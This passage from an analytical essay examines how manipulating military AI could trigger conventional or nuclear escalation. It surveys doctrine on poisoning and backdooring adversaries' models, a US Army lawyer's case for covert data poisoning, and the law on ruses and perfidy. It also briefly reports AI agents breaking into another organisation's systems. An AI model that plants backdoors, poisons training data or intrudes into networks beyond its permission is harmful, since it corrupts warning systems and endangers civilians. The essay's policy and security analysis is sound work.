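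Striking first is the only choice that cannot be reversed. Let p be the probability that B is about to attack, G the harm A would avoid by striking first if it is, and C the harm A would cause itself by striking if it is not. A strike makes sense only if:

p × G > (1 − p) × C

At p = 3%, G would have to be more than 32 times C. A nuclear strike on a country that can retaliate could hardly meet this condition, because an unnecessary nuclear war would be about as bad as the war the strike was meant to prevent. If G and C are equal, p has to exceed 50%.

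A small conventional strike, by contrast, such as shooting down an unmanned aircraft or destroying an empty radar station, might do little harm to A if it is mistaken and save a ship if it is justified. If G is ten times C, the strike seems worthwhile once p exceeds 9%. But C must also include B's response, and once A counts the chance of a wider war, the same strike may look much less sensible.

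In this example, A would do best to wait, restore a clean copy of the model and raise the readiness of forces that B cannot see. A can do this only if it has prepared those forces and the clean copy long before the crisis.

### How strong are the objections?

Nuclear powers have several warning systems, and deceiving them all would be extremely hard. The political scientist Jon Lindsay writes in the Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019) that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command and secretly controlling it "cannot be overstated". The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* counts over 200 components in the American nuclear command system. It also states that simpler AI is already used in areas including early-warning sensors. That does not mean one intruder could reach them all.

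This objection is convincing against the claim that a single altered model could produce a false warning of a nuclear attack. It is weaker when a model assesses whether a rival is preparing for war, because radar cannot confirm intentions. It does not apply to a patrol ship with one radar and a few minutes to decide.

Human authority over nuclear weapons, which China and the United States endorsed in 2024, is a second safeguard. It rules out a launch by software alone, but the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI elsewhere in the system may give leaders false confidence in their information. Like other human checks, their authority helps only if contrary evidence reaches them in time.

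Leaders have also been cautious in practice. Schneider reports that people have tended to be too careful about nuclear false alarms, and that studies of cyber incidents, wars and survey experiments find little sign that cyber operations make crises more violent. The Cato Institute reached a similar conclusion about earlier cyber operations. This record is good evidence that states tolerate a lot of spying and disruption, but weaker evidence of how a state would react if it discovered tampering with its missile warning in the middle of a crisis, because there is no well-documented case of that.

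In *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?*, Kroenig and Massa challenge the entanglement argument more directly. They argue that "use it or lose it" is false logic and that countries have often used weapons with both nuclear and conventional roles without causing a nuclear war. Their first point is strong, because a leader who fears losing some missiles still has every reason to avoid being destroyed in return. Their historical point is weaker. Nuclear-capable American bombers attacked Vietnam and Iraq, for example, but neither country had nuclear forces to lose.

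Some governments may also be less cautious than others. Schneider points to North Korea's 2022 nuclear law, which allows a nuclear strike if the leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is coming. A false assessment could lead directly to that judgement. North Korea may have written the law partly to frighten its enemies, so the law does not prove that its leaders would launch a strike in that situation.

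Finally, commanders who doubt their own systems might hold back from attacking, as many teams did in the wargames. But the same doubt could leave a force passive when a real attack comes, and some teams responded to it by delegating or automating a launch. Doubt makes a deliberate attack less likely in the short term but can make an accident more likely later.

### Which pathways survive?

| Pathway | Conventional escalation | Nuclear escalation |
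|---|---|---|
| A false warning prompts a strike | Plausible when one commander has minutes and few sources | Unlikely if leaders can see separate sensor data |
| A hidden attack provokes a larger response | The most plausible of the five | Possible if the attack damages nuclear forces or their warning systems |
| A local manipulation corrupts strategic warning | Plausible in a shared network | Possible, but depends on secret connections |
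| A discovered manipulation looks like preparation for attack | Plausible through alerts and limited strikes | Plausible through dispersal and delegation, unlikely as an immediate strike |
| A third party deceives one rival about another | Plausible as limited retaliation | Unlikely unless a serious crisis already exists |

These are judgements, not measured probabilities. All five remain plausible for conventional escalation because a limited strike needs fewer approvals, allows fewer checks and seems less harmful if it is a mistake. A hidden attack is the most plausible because the victim need not believe anything false about who is attacking. It requires only an overconfident attacker, and there were many in the wargames.

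A false warning seems unlikely to lead directly to a nuclear launch, at least for countries with several warning systems and forces that could survive a first strike. The more serious danger is gradual escalation: a country discovers the manipulation and disperses its forces, its rival goes on alert, the alert seems to confirm the suspicion, and leaders give more people the authority to launch. This can happen without anyone wanting a nuclear war. The Atlantic Council argues that the offensive use of AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold, which is consistent with this analysis. The risk depends more on whether the altered system also serves nuclear forces and how long its owners can investigate before they have to act.

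## Do states plan to manipulate each other's military AI, and what restrains them?

Chinese military writers openly discuss deceiving an opponent's AI, and at least one American officer has publicly argued for doing it in secret. Proven operations are much harder to find, but they would be even if states were altering each other's models, because a covert alteration works only while its victim is unaware of it.

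### Counter-AI warfare in China

Peter Singer and Tye Graham describe the Chinese approach in Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025). In May 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), argued that the best way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power simultaneously. Attacks on data include planting corrupted examples and using coatings and emitters to make one vehicle resemble another, even in its engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed to exploit a model's weaknesses. Attacks on computing power range from missile strikes on data centres to flooding sensors with electronic noise. A 2024 study by PLA researchers also lists backdoors as a means of attack.

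The PLA seems to practise the simpler methods. In an exercise at Zhurihe in Inner Mongolia, the Red force set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue force, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, gave away its own positions and lost more than half of its fire units. Red did not need to alter Blue's software. The same article describes a Chinese company, JX Gauss, that advertises inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, but the only evidence the article gives of Chinese interest in backdoors is the 2024 study. Newspaper essays and studies show what the PLA takes seriously, and the exercises show that it trains for some of it, but these sources are weak evidence that it has altered a foreign model or has orders to do so.

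PLA writers also worry about their own side's use of AI. PLA Daily warned in April 2025 that commanders could become dependent on it, and recommended war games in which officers practise overruling its bad advice.

### American, British, Russian and Israeli statements

C4ISRNET's opinion piece *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for an American doctrine of AI countermeasures. It suggests polluting China's language models, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders and attacking the hardware with radio-frequency weapons. It also uses Conway's law, that an organisation's software tends to mirror its structure, to predict where the flaws will be. In *Negative, suppression is VOID* (2021), Strom, a Marine Corps major, compared adversarial examples with data poisoning by trying both on simulated data. The first is a proposal and the second a staff-college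 paper, so neither shows what the US government does.

The American programmes described earlier, such as TrojAI and SABER, are defensive. Their findings could also be used in an attack, because a team that learns to deceive an American drone has learned something about deceiving a Chinese one. But the same is true of almost any security research, so it is weak evidence that the United States intends such attacks.

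In 2023 Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations, published an account of its "doctrine of cognitive effect". The force aims to weaken opponents' ability to plan by making them doubt their information or each other, sometimes without them realising that a cyber operation is responsible. Altering an opponent's threat assessment would fit this description well, though the doctrine is about computer systems in general.

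Russian military theorists have written since Soviet times about reflexive control, feeding an opponent information that leads it to choose, apparently freely, the decision you want. The closest thing to a documented Russian operation against AI involves civilian chatbots. In 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites, 33% of the time. A later study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review found a rate of only 5%, mostly on subjects where the chatbots had few other sources. The effect may therefore be small, and it is unclear how far the network's operators meant to influence chatbots.

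Israel's 2015 military strategy lists attack among its uses of cyberspace, but this is too general to show any plan against AI. Unnamed officials have claimed that Syrian radar showed a false picture during the 2007 raid on Syria, but this remains unconfirmed, and nobody has suggested that a trained model was involved.

### The case for covert poisoning

Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) makes the most detailed public argument for covertly corrupting an adversary's military AI. Its author, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that China and Russia increasingly depend on AI for reconnaissance and targeting, so corrupting their training data in peacetime would weaken them and give the United States an advantage. For example, a drone might fail to recognise American vehicles.

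Conti proposes doing this under Title 50 of the US Code, which governs covert action, meaning efforts to influence conditions abroad without acknowledging the American role. Covert action requires a formal decision by the president and notification of Congress. An intelligence agency would lead, with technical help from the military. Conti thinks a human agent inside a foreign laboratory or contractor would be most likely to succeed, though this is also the riskiest option.

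He accepts that the law of armed conflict does not bind such operations in peacetime but wants planners to follow its principles anyway. He says they should target only military systems, limit the altered behaviour to clearly military situations, and expect a concrete advantage. He writes that poisoning may make misidentification more likely but cannot guarantee it. He thinks even a discovered operation could help the attacker, because a rival that distrusts its AI may go back to slower human analysis.

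Conti's case is reasonable, since misleading a reconnaissance drone is less destructive than shooting it down, and requiring a president's signature is better than leaving the decision to an unsupervised unit. But the signature is not guaranteed, because a 2018 law treats clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, which US law exempts from the covert-action rules. The military might therefore be able to poison a model without the safeguard Conti relies on.

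Poisoned data can also reach the wrong models. Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, according to Symantec. It did little harm to most of them because its destructive code was designed to target one particular plant, which supports Conti's advice to limit the trigger. But poison in a public dataset affects everyone who trains on it. Images that cause a Chinese model to misjudge American aircraft might do the same to an ally's air-defence model. The ally could then shoot down friendly aircraft, as Patriot batteries did in 2003 after mislabelling them.

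Conti acknowledges the risk of retaliation in kind, and considers the United States particularly vulnerable because its armed forces and contractors use open-source, commercial and foreign data. This complicates his argument. PLA researchers already discuss poisoning models, so American operations would not be China's only reason to poison American ones, but those operations would make it harder for Washington to object.

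The biggest problem is misread intent. Conti lists "misfires, or overcorrections" by the adversary among the benefits of poisoning. If the adversary has nuclear weapons, a misfire could start the escalation that the operation was meant to avoid. The victim may also discover the alteration during a crisis and take it for preparation for an attack. By then the United States could hardly reassure the victim without admitting what it had done, and it might not know which models were still poisoned. Poisoning is therefore much easier to justify against a drone's target classifier than against any system that feeds strategic warning.

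### Ruses and perfidy

The rules on deception, which Conti's essay does not discuss, matter most once a war has begun. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of the law of armed conflict. Its examples include camouflage, decoys and misinformation. The US Army's 1956 field manual also listed planting false information and moving landmarks as ruses, and these are similar to poisoning a dataset.

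Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles someone to protection, or obliges the enemy to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Typical examples are pretending to be a civilian and pretending to surrender. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts an older ban on killing or wounding "treacherously".

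Whether an alteration is lawful can therefore depend on the label it produces. Suppose an air force alters its enemy's model to hide a bomber:

- If the bomber disappears from the display, that is probably a ruse, since it works like camouflage.
- If the display shows it as one of the defender's own aircraft, that is probably also a ruse, because the crew holds fire to protect its own side and not because the law requires it. The 1956 manual allowed troops to use the enemy's signals and passwords. Separate rules limit attacks under an enemy's flag or uniform, and it is debatable how far they extend to electronic identification.
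- If the display shows an airliner, the crew holds fire because airliners are civilian. If the bomber then kills them, there is a strong argument that this is perfidy.

The last case is less clear when no human reads the label. The Tallinn Manual, an influential but unofficial study of how international law applies to cyber operations, considers malware that poses as a legitimate medical signal to reach an officer's pacemaker. Most of its experts thought this could be perfidy even though it deceived only a machine, while others thought a person had to be deceived. A fully automatic air-defence battery that spares anything labelled an airliner would raise the same question.

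Other rules apply when an altered model directs fire. If a state makes its enemy's targeting software mark a school as a headquarters, hoping for a massacre it can publicise, it would in effect be attacking the school, even though the enemy fires the missile. A state that only wants the enemy's shells to miss has to consider where they will land. Conti makes a similar point about proportionality.

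Software that protects civilians has stronger legal protection. Warning people of air raids is a civil-defence task that the protocol protects, so suppressing a purely civilian siren system would be very hard to justify. If one model both sounds the sirens and guides interceptors, it may be a lawful military target, but the attacker must weigh the deaths of people who would not hear the alarm. The fused systems described earlier make this overlap more likely.

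### Promises about human control

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) found no dedicated framework for AI and nuclear weapons, and noted that existing initiatives mostly concern human control over nuclear decisions. Commitments to human control do little to help if manipulated AI gives the person in control false information.

Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes the American and Chinese statement of November 2024 as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The statement's wording, quoted in UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), is narrower. Both countries committed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but neither promised not to interfere with the other's AI.

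In November 2026 the two leaders apparently went further. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also said they had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would leave out smaller ones, such as a patrol boat opening fire. Bessent was giving an American account to a television channel, so the Chinese understanding could differ from both descriptions.

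Britain and France make a more useful promise: human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. "Informing" could well include early warning. But they would still be keeping the promise if a human supervised a warning model that an adversary had altered.

The UN General Assembly quoted both formulas in its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution lists "exploitation or intrusion" as a danger but does not ask states to refrain from either. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Britain and France can hardly have objected to human control itself, since the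 resolution cites their own policy. Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding. The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

A broader resolution on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5. The United States had supported a similar text in 2024 but opposed this one, warning of "a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The resolution led to three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. The United States did not attend, Russia rejected any binding measures, and the participants agreed on little except that further talks would be useful (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

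The political declaration on military AI, launched by the United States in 2023, had 58 endorsing states by late 2024, but neither China nor Russia was among them. Endorsing states make promises about their own military AI, namely to test it, train its users and be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The first version included the formula about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped it. At a related summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed a new set of principles, and the United States and China did not, according to Reuters.

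At the end of separate talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, nations agreed to keep discussing possible rules for up to two more years (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)). Those rules would concern weapons with little human oversight, so they might not affect warning software.

### The incident channel

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI, and neither defines an incident.

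The channel was still a goal when Bessent spoke before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. As of 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo suggests an alert could be triggered if an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's websites. Both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report such incidents. Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and thinks any incident that affects nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

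The channel would probably work best for accidents. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese warning network, Washington would have good reason to say so, provided it knew in time. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents four days after Hugging Face had made it public, and a similar delay would be far too long in a fast crisis. A state that altered a model on purpose would deny it, and a victim may not want to tell a rival that its warning system is unreliable. The two states could still use the channel for simple messages, such as explaining why missile launchers are leaving their bases.

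### Could states put warning systems off limits?

The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement is a useful precedent. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement has no end date, but it does not forbid interference, and China is not a party. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, did forbid interference with the satellites and other technical means used to verify compliance, but it expired in February 2026.

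Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that the United States seek an agreement with Russia, China and others not to intrude into nuclear command systems. Such an agreement could also cover warning systems, since every nuclear power is safer if its rivals do not see attacks that aren't happening. It would be harder to agree not to cause missed attacks, because a state planning a surprise attack would benefit from them. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they spoke of preventing nuclear war, but analysts did not expect major agreements (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026)).

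Some other states want to go further. Sakshi's *ఏఐ చేతికి అణు బాంబులు.. 75 దేశాల ఆందోళన!*, a Telugu-language report, describes a review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons, where 75 countries warned about the use of AI in early-warning systems as well as in nuclear command. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

Verification would be very difficult. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images, but secret access may consist of a stolen password or knowledge of a software flaw, which a spy agency can copy and store anywhere. To prove that a warning system has not been compromised, its owner would have to let foreign inspectors examine it, and they would learn how to attack it.

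The victim could still catch some violations itself. Suppose it has a chance q of finding any given hidden access in a year, and the rival keeps n of them for t years. If the discoveries are independent:

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿᵗ

If each access has a 10% chance of being discovered each year (q = 10%), a state that keeps five accesses for five years has a 93% chance of at least one discovery, compared with 10% for a state that keeps one access for one year. A ban could therefore make a large, permanent programme risky, but it would do little to stop a state from keeping one access for one crisis. The victim would also have to prove who was responsible.

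The ban would have to cover spying as well as alteration, because the victim often cannot tell them apart. Including spying is probably the main political obstacle, because a state that gives up all access to a rival's warning network loses intelligence that might reassure it in a crisis, and it can't be sure that the rival has done the same. The two sides would also have to say which systems are off limits. This is hard when one network serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and naming the systems gives the other side a list of the most valuable targets.

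Some measures need no verification. A government can require its leader's approval before its agencies enter another state's nuclear warning network, which would at least prevent intrusions the leader does not know about. It can also separate its own nuclear warning network from its conventional ones, so that a rival trying to deceive an air-defence battery does not enter the nuclear system by mistake. Separating the networks costs money but does not require an agreement with the rival.
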